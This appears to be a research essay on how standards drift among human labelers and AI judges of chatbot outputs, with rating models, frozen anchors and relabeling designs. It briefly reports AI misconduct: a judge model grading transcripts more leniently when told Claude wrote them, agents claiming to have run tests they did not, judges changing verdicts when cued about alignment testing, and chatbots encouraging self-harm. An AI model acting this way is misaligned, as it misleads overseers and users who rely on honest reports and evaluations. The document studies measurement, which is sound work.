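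Students, not AI models, wrote the essays, and all of these judges are older than today's leading ones. Still, the result contradicts a common belief that newer judges are stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested that belief on proposals derived from machine-learning conference papers. It used three pairs of models with downloadable weights, so no company could change a judge without the researchers' knowledge. The newer Qwen was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter than its predecessor on a set of specially chosen proposals, but not clearly stricter on a larger pool.

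The newer Mistral model failed differently, giving 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score while still writing specific comments on each. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, part of the spread in its scores came back. On code reviews, the same model distinguished good work from bad without trouble.

New judges also ranked the proposals differently. When Qwen was replaced by its successor, 37 percent of the proposals in the judge's top 30 percent changed. The figure was 39 percent for Gemma and 59 percent for Mistral. Some of these changes would occur even if the same judge scored everything twice, because its scores vary a little. But a change in ranking matters more for preference labels than a change in the average score, which cancels out when a judge compares two answers. A change in ranking can also be an improvement, as the newer Qwen and Gemma models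 separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than their predecessors did.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied the replacement of one AI judge with another on four datasets of judgments. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 4-billion-parameter one gave a robust improvement, but further increases up to 32 billion did not, and neither did successive releases of MiniMax's models. Stronger judges were less biased by an answer's length or position, but the bias didn't disappear. After a developer upgrades its judge, long answers may therefore win less often, even if users like them as much as before.

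Changing an AI judge's prompt can shift its standards, just as changing the model can. To imitate an unannounced policy change, *Who Drifted* (2026) rescored about 1,500 responses from each of two datasets with a harsher prompt, which included an instruction to choose the lower score when torn between two. Using several judges doesn't protect against drift if their standards all shift together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that AI judges can agree with one another while moving away from human judgment.

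### Comparability in system cards

AI companies publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, with most major releases. They often warn in these cards that figures for older models may differ from those published earlier. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes under several tables that older models' results differ from those in previous cards "due to routine evaluation updates." In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that values for older models may vary slightly from those it published at launch. OpenAI takes these values from the latest versions of the older models, so a difference between two cards could come from the test or from the model.

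Comparing models within one card is reasonable, but a trend drawn from one number per card mixes standards.

In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker tries to get a model to carry out harmful hacking, and the company counts how often the attacker succeeds. Since its previous report, Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven, improved the isolated computers on which the test runs, standardized the number of runs, and switched to a newer grader model for spotting cheating. It reran four models under the new setup, so their results can be compared with one another. The rerun can't show how much the new grader affected the results, because Anthropic made the other changes at the same time.

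The same card includes a broad audit of Claude's behavior, in which Claude Mythos 5 judged about 4,100 simulated sessions, compared with 2,300 in an earlier audit described in *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Anthropic advises readers to use the scores mainly for comparing models. It also found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. If Mythos 5.1 became the next judge and knew that Claude wrote the transcripts, Claude's scores could improve even if its behavior stayed the same.

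### Better models and rarer failures

When threatening faces became rare, the students in Levari's study began to judge milder faces as threatening. AI failures are already rare on some tests. In the September card, recent Claude models gave harmless responses to about 95 to 97 percent of harmful requests, even without the extra instructions they get on Anthropic's website. Human labelers who read hundreds of such responses might well start to flag milder ones as harmful. Nobody seems to have tested this on human labelers or AI judges.

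An AI judge that scores each output separately, without seeing the previous ones, has no record of how common failures have been. It is therefore unlikely to shift as Levari's students did unless somebody retrains it on labels from people who have shifted. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most AI judges kept most of their verdicts when researchers supplied new context, and changed them more often for unfamiliar material. This rigidity should protect against drift, but it might also make a judge disregard a revised guideline.

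Developers change the material on purpose, too. OpenAI found that its models had little left to gain on some older safety tests, so it built new ones around cases the models still handled badly. It cautioned that error rates on the new tests don't represent ordinary use. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. The new influence tests in the September card include requests that look like ordinary editing or debugging.

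An unchanged model may score worse on tests like these because the questions have become harder, even if the markers are no stricter. The process resembles Levari's experiments in that attention moves to subtler failures once the blatant ones disappear, but here the developers know they are making that shift.

A judge can also seem to drift when only the material has changed. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains that common measures of a judge's quality depend on how frequent violations are. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of acceptable outputs. If half of all outputs are violations, 95 percent of its flags are correct. If one in 20 is a violation, only 49 percent of its flags are correct. The judge seems to have become too quick to flag, though it treats each output as before. *PromptOps* (2026) defines "judge drift" as any loss of agreement between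 a fixed judge and the human policy it should follow, including losses that come only from new kinds of cases. Such a loss is a problem for developers, but it needn't mean that a standard has changed.

Users' preferences may also change. OpenAI's release notes for 2026 describe a March update that cut unnecessary caveats, which the company attributes to user feedback, and a May update that made answers less bullet-heavy. A labeler who accepted a page of bullet points in 2024 and marked it down in 2026 might be accurately tracking a change in users' tastes. Or users may have disliked bullet points all along and complained only when every answer had them. Today's users could compare stored answers from 2024, but that would show their current preferences, and only labels made in 2024 can show what people preferred then.

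### Coders and judges

The evidence of a changed standard is strongest for AI judges, because researchers have kept the material fixed, replaced only the judge, and found shifts much larger than the noise. Coders play the same role in human rights scoring, but the PTS experiment found little change in their standards from 2005 to 2015, so the suspected source of drift there is the monitors. This difference isn't very surprising, because a developer can replace all of its AI judges in an afternoon.

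The changes also follow different patterns. Fariss estimates a gradual move toward strictness, whereas AI judges shift abruptly in both directions, as the Sonnet models did when scores rose by 45 points and then fell by 133. The State Department's 2025 order is a closer match to the AI judges because it caused a sudden break with uneven effects. The closest parallel to Fariss's theory would be human labelers gradually becoming stricter together, but there is hardly any evidence for or against that. Nor does anyone seem to have measured drift when labelers judge an AI agent's long task from a summary, even though the summary plays the same role as a monitor's report in human rights coding.

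## How could preference labels be corrected for drift?

If a developer stores a chatbot's answers and asks labelers to rate them again each year, it can detect a change in the labelers' standard, estimate how large the change was, and estimate what this year's outputs would have scored under last year's standard. For absolute ratings, this requires only small changes to Fariss's model. One kind of drift doesn't affect pairwise comparisons, but the other kind is harder to correct.

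### A rating model with moving cut points

Suppose every output *i* has a quality θ_i that nobody observes directly. The probability that labeler *r* gives it score *k* in period *t* is

P(y_irt = k) = F(α_tk + s_r − θ_i) − F(α_t,k−1 + s_r − θ_i)

where F is the same S-shaped curve as before and higher scores are better. The cut points α_tk belong to the period, and s_r is the labeler's own severity, which averages zero across labelers. If either rises, an output must be better to get the same score. A yes-or-no label has only one cut point, and the probability that a labeler flags an output as bad is F(α_t + s_r − θ_i).

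In Fariss's model a country's θ can change every year, so he needs mass killings to link one year to the next. A stored answer doesn't change, so if labelers rate the same answers in both periods, each one has a single θ. Raising θ for everything rated in the second period would also raise it for these shared answers in the first, which would worsen the fit to the first period's ratings. The shared answers can be ordinary ones, so this method doesn't require the assumption that a rare, extreme event changes in step with everyday conduct.

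If some labelers work in both periods, the model can separate the effect of stricter labelers joining from the effect of individual labelers becoming stricter. This isn't possible when every labeler is replaced, such as when one AI judge replaces another, because raising every new labeler's severity has the same effect as raising the cut points. The correction still works because it needs only the sum of the two effects.

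A developer could build the same idea into training by replacing θ_i with the reward model's output. The reward model could then learn from several years of ratings without treating a year's stricter standards as a drop in answer quality. It would also partly link the years without frozen items, because it has to give similar answers similar rewards. But newer models often have a recognizable style, and if the reward model is flexible, training might lower the rewards for that style instead of moving the cut points.

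### What researchers have already built

Most of this model already exists. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), by Kennedy and colleagues, applied the exam boards' many-facet Rasch model to social media comments. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its sentiment to whether it called for genocide. The model separately estimated how hateful each comment was, how hard each question was to endorse, and how severe each annotator was. The dataset has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators.

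Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, then placed AI raters on that human scale. They used 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human labels, then estimated the AI raters' severity. A drift correction would estimate the severity of a later year's labelers in the same way.

Across 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (r = 0.52). A platform that upgraded its AI rater might therefore report less hate speech even if its users' posts hadn't changed. Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the answer categories for dehumanization, violence and genocide didn't work as ordered steps for AI raters, even though the raters largely agreed with one another about violence. The cut-point model assumes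 that the categories are ordered, so a developer should check this before using the model.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labeling errors into parts due to the item, the annotator and the situation, such as fatigue. Its model has no part for a shift in standards that all annotators share in one period. If each item is labeled in only one period, such a shift would look like a property of the items.

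*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) comes closer to correcting for drift. It models three-level alignment scores with a separate term for each AI judge and records the policy version in force for each score. It also checks a rolling window of scores for sudden changes and repeats its reliability checks on recent samples. But recent samples alone can't show how an earlier judge would have scored the same material, so a developer couldn't use them to convert this year's scores to last year's standard.

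### An invented example with 400 frozen answers

Suppose labelers flag 20 percent of a chatbot's outputs as harmful in each of two years, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have improved. In both years they also label the same 400 frozen items, mixed in with the new outputs:

| | Flagged in year 2 | Not flagged in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in year 1 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Not flagged in year 1 | 50 | 270 | 320 |
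| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The frozen items didn't change, but the share that labelers flagged rose from 20 to 30 percent. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), that is a rise of 0.54, from −1.39 to −0.85. Subtracting 0.54 from the log-odds of the second year's 20 percent gives −1.93, or 12.7 percent. By the first year's standard, the share of harmful outputs fell by more than a third.

Only the 60 items whose label changed provide evidence of a shift. The standard error of the 10-point rise is √(60 − 40²/400) / 400, or about 1.9 points. Treating the two years as unrelated sets of items, as the published test of the PTS experiment did, would give 3.0 points. A 95 percent interval for the log-odds shift runs from 0.34 to 0.74, which puts the corrected rate between about 11 and 15 percent. This interval omits the sampling error in the second year's 20 percent rate, which is small if labelers see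 thousands of outputs. It also treats the 400 items as independent, which is doubtful if only a handful of people labeled them.

The calculation assumes that the standard moved equally for all items. Suppose 100 of the frozen items were medical answers and all of the net increase of 40 flags came from them. Then the second year's medical outputs would need a much larger correction than 0.54, and its other outputs would need none. If the chatbot got few medical questions that year, its true rate would still be close to 20 percent.

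Even an equal shift can't automatically be applied to the second year's outputs, because 0.54 describes the shift in the overall rate, not the shift for a single item. The rating model would estimate the shift for a single item from the log of the ratio of the changes, ln(50/10) = 1.61. The overall rate moves less because most items are so clearly harmless or harmful that a stricter cut point doesn't change their label. The 12.7 percent estimate therefore also assumes that the second year's outputs are spread around the cut point about as widely as the frozen items. If those outputs were all equally borderline, the corrected rate would be about 5 percent.

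*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, reports a small version of this design with human labelers. Two annotators marked which passages they found annoying, and each later relabeled 80 passages without knowing it. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which suggests no drift. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it.

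The second annotator also called 5.6 percent of one group of passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, which was done on a different day. The repeats can't show whether a stricter standard caused that increase. Only two labels changed among them, and two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Eighty repeats are too few to detect drift in a label that annotators seldom use.

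### When the standard moves unevenly

The assumption of an equal shift often fails for AI judges. In the experiment by Zhang and Yang, the newer Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the weakest third of research proposals, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 on the strongest. The average shift was 0.11, so correcting every score by that average would have left most proposals about as badly scored as before.

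The Qwen judge became more lenient on all three groups, so correcting its average made more sense. But even for this judge, the best linear conversion from old scores to new ones accounted for less than 8 percent of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If only the level of the scores moved, the developer can recalibrate. If the new judge ranks items differently, the developer should rescore the old items or keep the old judge, because no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, as the newer Mistral did, the developer shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the judges are enough to determine which case applies, though they set the thresholds after seeing much of their data.

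With those thresholds fixed, they tested replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the judge. On 48 frozen proposals the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to require recalibration under their rule. On the wider pool it was stricter by 0.73, so the frozen proposals showed the correct direction of the shift but understated its size by more than a third. Recalibrating still reduced the share of proposals on which the two judges disagreed about a cutoff, from 33 to 19 percent.

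They also tested whether the old and new versions of the Qwen and Gemma judges differed only in the information they had, much as one might ask whether human rights monitors applied a stricter norm or just had better information. Giving both versions identical facts about each proposal changed the gap between them by 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This suggests that the versions applied different standards, but the facts touched on only about 5 percent of the flaws that human reviewers had identified, so a fuller set might have made more difference.

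Averages are easier to correct than individual scores. Sunkavalli recalibrated each version of an essay judge on 100 essays that people had scored. The false decline of 133 points between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 shrank to almost nothing on average, and a single recalibration would usually bring the measured change within 13 points of the true one. But across all the judges, the typical error on an individual essay fell only from 191 to 160 points.

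At a pass mark of 600, recalibration cut the share of all essays that Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56 to 10 percent, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1 to 16 percent. A developer could therefore trust a corrected yearly average much more readily than a corrected label on one output.

If the shift varies by type of output, the rating model can estimate a separate shift for each type. This requires more frozen items, because an estimate based on a quarter as many items has a margin of error about twice as wide.

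Developers also need to know when to recalibrate. In *Who Drifted*, a monitor regularly adds human-labeled items to the stream that an AI judge is scoring. Changes to the product can't affect those items, so if the judge's scores move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. The monitor detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs, and it correctly identified a harsher prompt as the cause in 110 of 120. The common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised false alarms in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed.

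The monitor identifies whether the product or the judge changed, but it doesn't correct any scores. If both seem to change at about the same time, it attributes the change to the judge, so it can miss a real decline in the product.

### Why comparisons cancel some drift

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for pairwise labels, gives the probability that A beats B as F(u_A − u_B), where u is each answer's reward. If labelers become stricter toward both answers by the same amount, the difference u_A − u_B doesn't change, so this drift needs no correction or frozen items.

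A developer with absolute ratings can get some of this protection by turning them into comparisons. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) did so with clinicians' ratings of possible answers to questions in mental health care. It counted a preference whenever a clinician rated one answer above another, and it ignored ties. But comparisons within one year can't show whether that year's answers were better overall than the previous year's, which is the kind of question the human rights debate is about.

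Cancellation fails when labelers change how much weight they give each criterion. In another invented example, u is an answer's helpfulness score plus *w* times its safety score, where *w* is the weight on safety. Answer A scores 2 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and answer B scores 1 on helpfulness and 1.5 on safety.

| Safety weight | u_A | u_B | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.56 |
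| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.38 |

Doubling the weight changes A from slightly favored to likely to lose. If A came from a developer's old model and B from its new one, the new model's win rate on such pairs would rise from 44 to 62 percent even though neither model had changed.

The correction depends on how much the two answers differ in safety, so no single number works for every pair. In this example, returning to the old weight adds 0.75 to the log-odds in favor of A (0.5 × 1.5). A pair of equally safe answers needs no adjustment, and a pair in which A is safer needs one in the opposite direction. The developer therefore has to estimate the weights for each period, which requires scores on each criterion and frozen pairs in which the more helpful answer is less safe.

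*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a partial correction. It keeps a fixed set of criteria, taken from research on moral values, and re-estimates their weights from people's answers to calibration questions. The researchers tested it on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values they specified by hand. Such a test can show whether the method recovers the weights of people who choose by those criteria, but not that real labelers choose that way.

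A guideline may also introduce a criterion that nobody scored before. When OpenAI added its section on emotional reliance in October 2025, a model with weights only for helpfulness and safety could not have represented the change. Someone would first have to score the old answers for emotional reliance.

Changes in who does the labeling can also look like changes in weights. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts people who label racist texts into groups with different ideas of what makes a text more racist. If one group supplied more of the labels this year than last, the average weights would move even though nobody had changed their mind.

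### Giving old labels less weight

Research on training has mostly followed the newest preferences instead, giving older ones less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The modified version, NS-DPO, multiplies each comparison's influence on training by γ^(T−t−1), where *T* is the present, *t* is when the labeler made the choice, and γ is below 1. At γ = 0.95, a value the paper uses in several experiments, a label loses half its weight about every 14 periods.

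The tests of NS-DPO used Llama 2 and artificial drift. In one, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the latest preferences correctly more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary methods. When preferences changed suddenly and late, its advantage reached 20 points. It did no worse than ordinary DPO when preferences had not changed.

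These results are good for a developer that wants its model to match current preferences, but they don't help anyone compare this year's labels with last year's. Preference comparisons leave the overall level of the reward undetermined in every period, and Son and colleagues fix that level in their theory by requiring the model's parameters to sum to zero in each period. This is harmless for predicting choices, but it makes levels from different periods incomparable, as does the yearly recentering in Cingranelli and Filippov's alternative model.

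Discounting older labels also assumes that the newest labels are the best ones. If labelers had become careless, NS-DPO would train the model more heavily on their careless labels. If they had only become uniformly stricter, their old comparisons would still be valid, and discounting would waste them.

Most later methods aim to track current preferences. *ATLAS* (2026) periodically updates the reference model, the version that training keeps the new model close to. Its mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified setting, not to full language model training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers current preferences from a few examples instead of retraining. It also uses people's response times, because their choices alone don't determine the reward. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and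 colleagues (2025) aim for a model that still performs well when preferences differ from those in the training data.

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) treats the weighting of new labels against old ones as a conflict over values and asks whether safety rules should override recent preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that standard training methods assume stable preferences. A discount factor can't determine whether a shift in preferences is moral change or noise.

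### Has anyone applied a model like Fariss's?

Nobody seems to have fitted alignment labels with a model whose cut points move by period and whose scale is held in place by fixed items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reviews recent studies that apply related models to AI judges, and describes their topics as severity, consistency and agreement with people.

One of those studies, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), gives an AI judge the same outputs under several versions of a prompt, such as one with a typo and one with different wording, and estimates separate cut points for each version. Replacing the prompt versions with dates would produce the rating model above, except that it would not include the labelers' individual severity.

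*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) comes closest to correcting human ratings of AI outputs for drift. It reanalyzes 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries in an early OpenAI project on learning from human feedback. In the raw averages, the T5 model scored highest among the AI systems. After adjustment for the raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries.

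That ranking is suggestive at best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each system separately, so zero may not mean the same quality for all of them. A joint model of all the systems had identification problems. They present the work as a proof of concept, and their model has no term for time.

The main obstacle is probably a lack of suitable data. A developer would need the date of each label, the labeler's identity, the guideline version and a set of items that labelers rated in more than one period. Ghafouri and colleagues found that repeat ratings are rare in the widely used preference datasets.

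Researchers could already try the model on AI judges, because Sunkavalli has published the scores that twelve judges gave to the same essays. Three of the judges are successive versions of Sonnet, which could stand in for three periods. Researchers could fit separate cut points to each version on half of the essays, then predict its scores on the other half. This would show how much of the change in scores a moving standard can explain.

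## What could serve as a fixed anchor for AI labels?

A rating model with moving cut points needs something fixed to hold its scale in place. Stored answers are the obvious choice, but a developer could also use invented examples, an old AI judge, outcomes that someone can check, or records of serious harm. Each depends on something staying constant:

| Anchor | What must stay constant | How it can fail |
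|---|---|---|
| Frozen outputs, relabeled each period | How good each output is | Facts go out of date, or labelers recognize old outputs |
| Invented vignettes | How labelers read them, and whether they judge real outputs by the same standard | Labelers treat them as a special case |
| A frozen AI judge | Its accuracy | New outputs differ from those on which the developer validated it |
| Checkable outcomes | The check, and its relation to what labelers judge | They cover only part of what labels cover |
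| Severe incidents | The chance that a harm gets reported, and the link between severe and mild failures | They are rare, and reporting changes |

### Frozen outputs and vignettes

The quality of a stored answer can change even though its wording doesn't. If a chatbot correctly named a country's prime minister in 2024, a labeler in 2026 may rightly mark the same answer wrong. Developers should leave such answers out of the frozen set, along with advice about prices, laws or software versions. Labelers may also recognize an old model's style and rate its answers more harshly or more leniently because of their age.

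A frozen set of easy items makes a poor anchor. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports how consistently its author annotated the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which the same phrases recur. Working weeks or months apart with no record of earlier decisions, the author gave repeated phrases the same part of speech 99.3 percent of the time. The paper treats this as an upper limit, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently. A frozen set of plainly good and plainly harmful answers would probably look just as stable, even if labelers had changed their minds about everything in between.

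Frozen sets also need replacing eventually. *Who Drifted* recommends refreshing the items if the standard behind their human labels has changed, but each replacement adds error. In the earlier example with 400 frozen items, the yearly shift in log-odds had a standard error of about 0.10. If a developer used a different 400 items for every pair of years, the standard error after ten years would be 0.10 × √10, or about 0.32. The margin of error would be larger than the example's one-year shift of 0.54. Keeping a core of items for the whole period avoids most of this added error.

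The writer of a vignette can leave out dates and vary one feature, such as flattery, while keeping the rest the same. But the vignette works as an anchor only if labelers understand it the same way each year and judge it as they judge real outputs. Survey researchers make similar assumptions when they use vignettes to compare people. *Slipping Anchor?* (2011) tested both assumptions on older English people's ratings of mental and physical functioning and rejected them. The problem may be smaller for AI labels, because a developer can write a vignette as an ordinary chatbot answer and mix it with real ones, whereas the survey respondents had to judge invented strangers and then themselves.

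### A frozen judge

An AI judge with downloadable weights, a stored prompt and fixed settings will apply the same standard for as long as someone keeps the files. It will also keep its blind spots, and it may become less accurate as the outputs it judges change.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models as judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models. Each judge saw two answers to a math problem and had to pick the correct one. All three did worse on answers from stronger, newer models. Some of the drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But training on the newer answers improved the judges' accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated training was part of the cause.

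Software that checks automatic bug fixes has the same weakness. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a test of nine such checkers on 1,988 fixes from a single repair program. The checkers that relied on similarity or learned patterns did worse on these new fixes.

Lower accuracy distorts a trend when the errors are mostly in one direction. A judge that detects crude flattery but misses subtler forms will show an improvement when models have only started flattering more subtly. Developers also have to keep the frozen judge out of training, or their models will learn to produce whatever it scores highly.

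### Outcomes that someone can check

Some failures leave evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's rating. For example, a software patch may fail its tests, or an agent may tell a user it ran the tests when the log shows it didn't.

Tests cover only part of what reviewers care about. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing where each patch came from. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed a benchmark's automatic tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. Some patches were badly written, and others broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one particular change, so a different but correct solution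 may fail.

Counts of confirmed deception depend on how hard people look for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies find more violations when they invest more in detection, and that their criteria for detecting and reporting violations may change. A developer could run one fixed check on all its stored logs, but the check would still miss an agent that misled a user by leaving something out.

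Labelers may also miss what the developer knows about an answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), AI judges used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the judges also received the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Before using known answers to define the ends of a scale, developers should measure how much labelers' ratings change when they are given the correct answer.

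### Records of severe incidents

Severe AI incidents are the closest parallel to the mass killings that Fariss used as an anchor. Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. This bias probably changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that public attention to AI will increase reporting, but that coverage of individual incidents will decline as AI becomes routine.

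Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of reported incidents combines how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often use leads to harm. Their main case is chatbots that encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. Searching the AI Incident Database with a language model, they counted two instances in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that described broad patterns instead of single cases. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

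After removing duplicates and entries of this kind from a second database, run by the OECD, they found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, four cases would split at least this unevenly between the two years about 62 percent of the time.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore turned to usage figures as an anchor. They estimate that conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, while those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60 to 33 percent. But this fall is based on OpenAI's own grading of which responses were "desired", so the anchor itself depends on labels. OpenAI published the figures for several models together, which makes it less likely that the grading standard changed between them.

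New reporting laws offer little help so far. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union and California require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires anyone to publish the reports.

### Rare harms and common ones

Suppose severe incidents become rarer while labelers flag the same share of answers for flattery. A model like Fariss's, anchored to incidents, would estimate that labelers had become stricter about flattery. But the developer may have fixed the dangerous failures without reducing flattery. Cingranelli and Filippov raised the same objection about mass killing and torture, and it is at least as strong here. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that the two incident databases it used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually seldom appear. Flattery, such as a chatbot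 praising a mediocre business plan, is unlikely to be reported at all.

Data from METR show how an anchor could create the appearance of drift. Between the 2024 and 2025 agents, the pass rate on automatic tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' approval rate. If a model held the tests fixed and let the maintainers' cut point vary by the agent's release date, it would estimate that the maintainers were stricter toward newer agents. Yet the same maintainers reviewed old and new agents' patches in one study, without knowing which was which. The difference in growth is uncertain (standard error 5.5 points), but if it is real, the apparent change in the reviewers would be due to a weakness of the tests.

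Frozen examples of flattering and evasive answers can directly anchor the labels for flattery and evasiveness, so frozen outputs are the best main anchor. Checkable outcomes can serve as a second anchor where they exist. Incident records are better used to study serious harm than to anchor labels.

### Testing where the trend comes from

A developer with at least two anchors can re-estimate the trend with each one left out in turn. If the trend barely changes, it doesn't depend much on any single anchor. If half of the improvement disappears without the frozen judge, readers should know that before they rely on the result. The anchors should have different weaknesses, because leaving one out won't reveal a weakness they all share.

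Cingranelli and Filippov's experiment suggests a second test. The developer keeps the anchors, replaces the labels on all other outputs with random values, and refits the model. The random labels should have the same frequencies in every period so that they contain no trend.

If the estimated trend persists, the anchors alone may be producing it, though that is not the only possible explanation. In the 400-item example, labelers flagged 20 percent of new outputs in both years. The corrected rate of 12.7 percent depends on the labels, but random labels that also flagged 20 percent would give the same rate.

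Replacing the ordinary labels with random ones that follow an invented trend would show whether the ordinary labels affect the estimated trend. If the random labels flagged 30 percent of the second year's outputs, the correction from the frozen items would give a rate of 20 percent, and the improvement would disappear, as it should. With incidents as the only anchor, the model would still estimate the original improvement and count the extra flags as stricter labeling. That result would show that the ordinary labels had contributed nothing to the trend.

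### A blinded relabeling experiment

A labeling team can adapt the experiment in which PTS coders rescored old reports, provided that it has kept these records for every label:

- the request and the full output, plus any summary that the labeler saw
- the version of the guidelines
- the labeler's identifier, or the AI judge's exact version, prompt and settings
- the date, the time and the item's place in the session
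- an AI judge's raw answer, and what the software did if it couldn't read a score from it

For an agent's task, the full output includes the log. A team that stored only the summaries couldn't tell whether a new summarizing tool had changed what labelers see. Labeling times take little effort to record but are easy to neglect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* relied on them to find that 60 percent of its tweets had labels given more than a day apart. Yang and colleagues count the handling of unreadable answers as part of a judge's reliability.

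The team should draw the old outputs at random, regardless of their original labels, for the same reason as with exam scripts. METR's maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent. METR treats the shortfall as noise. Because the set contained only accepted patches, it can't show whether standards had risen.

Next, the team removes dates, model names and version numbers, and mixes the old outputs with current ones in random order. Labelers shouldn't know the purpose of the study. Afterward they can guess which outputs were old, and the team can check whether the outputs they guessed were old got harsher labels. A separate group that labels only old outputs would show whether seeing newer outputs makes labelers judge the old ones more harshly.

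AI judges also need to be blind to the purpose of a drift study. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), a cue about alignment testing reduced how much the chance of success affected the judgments of 19 out of 20 models. A prompt that mentions a drift study could likewise change the standard the study is meant to measure.

To separate the guidelines from the people, the team has old and new labelers each apply both the old and the new guidelines to the same old outputs. Suppose the original labels flagged 20 percent of them, and the experiment gives these invented results:

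| | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers from the first period | 23% | 30% |
| New labelers | 25% | 34% |

The original labelers have become 3 points stricter, and the new labelers are another 2 points stricter under the same guidelines. The new guidelines add 7 points for the original labelers and 9 for the new ones. Relabeling the outputs only under current conditions would have shown a rise from 20 to 34 percent, but not that the guidelines caused at least half of it.

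The 23 percent figure is the least certain, because people who have used the new guidelines for a year may be unable to ignore them. The team should also compare returning labelers with their own earlier labels, since the labelers who left may have been more lenient. A stored AI judge run with its old prompt avoids both problems.

The analysis should then track each output and count the changes in each direction, separately for each type of output and each labeler, because averages can hide many of these changes. When *Who Drifted* changed a judge's model or prompt, the share of items that kept exactly the same score ranged from 26 to 84 percent, depending on the change and the criterion. The new model was more lenient than the old one on helpfulness but about equally lenient on correctness.

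### How many outputs to relabel

For a yes-or-no label, the number of old outputs needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × ψ / δ²

where ψ is the share of outputs whose label changes in either direction and δ is the net shift that the team wants to detect. The constant, (1.96 + 0.84)², gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 percent significance level.

In the 400-item example, 15 percent of labels changed. At that rate, a team needs about 120 outputs to detect a net shift of 10 points, 470 for 5 points and 2,900 for 2 points. A team with less consistent labelers would need more outputs. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the two annotators changed 24 and 16 percent of their labels on hidden repeats, although few of those changes involved the label "annoying".

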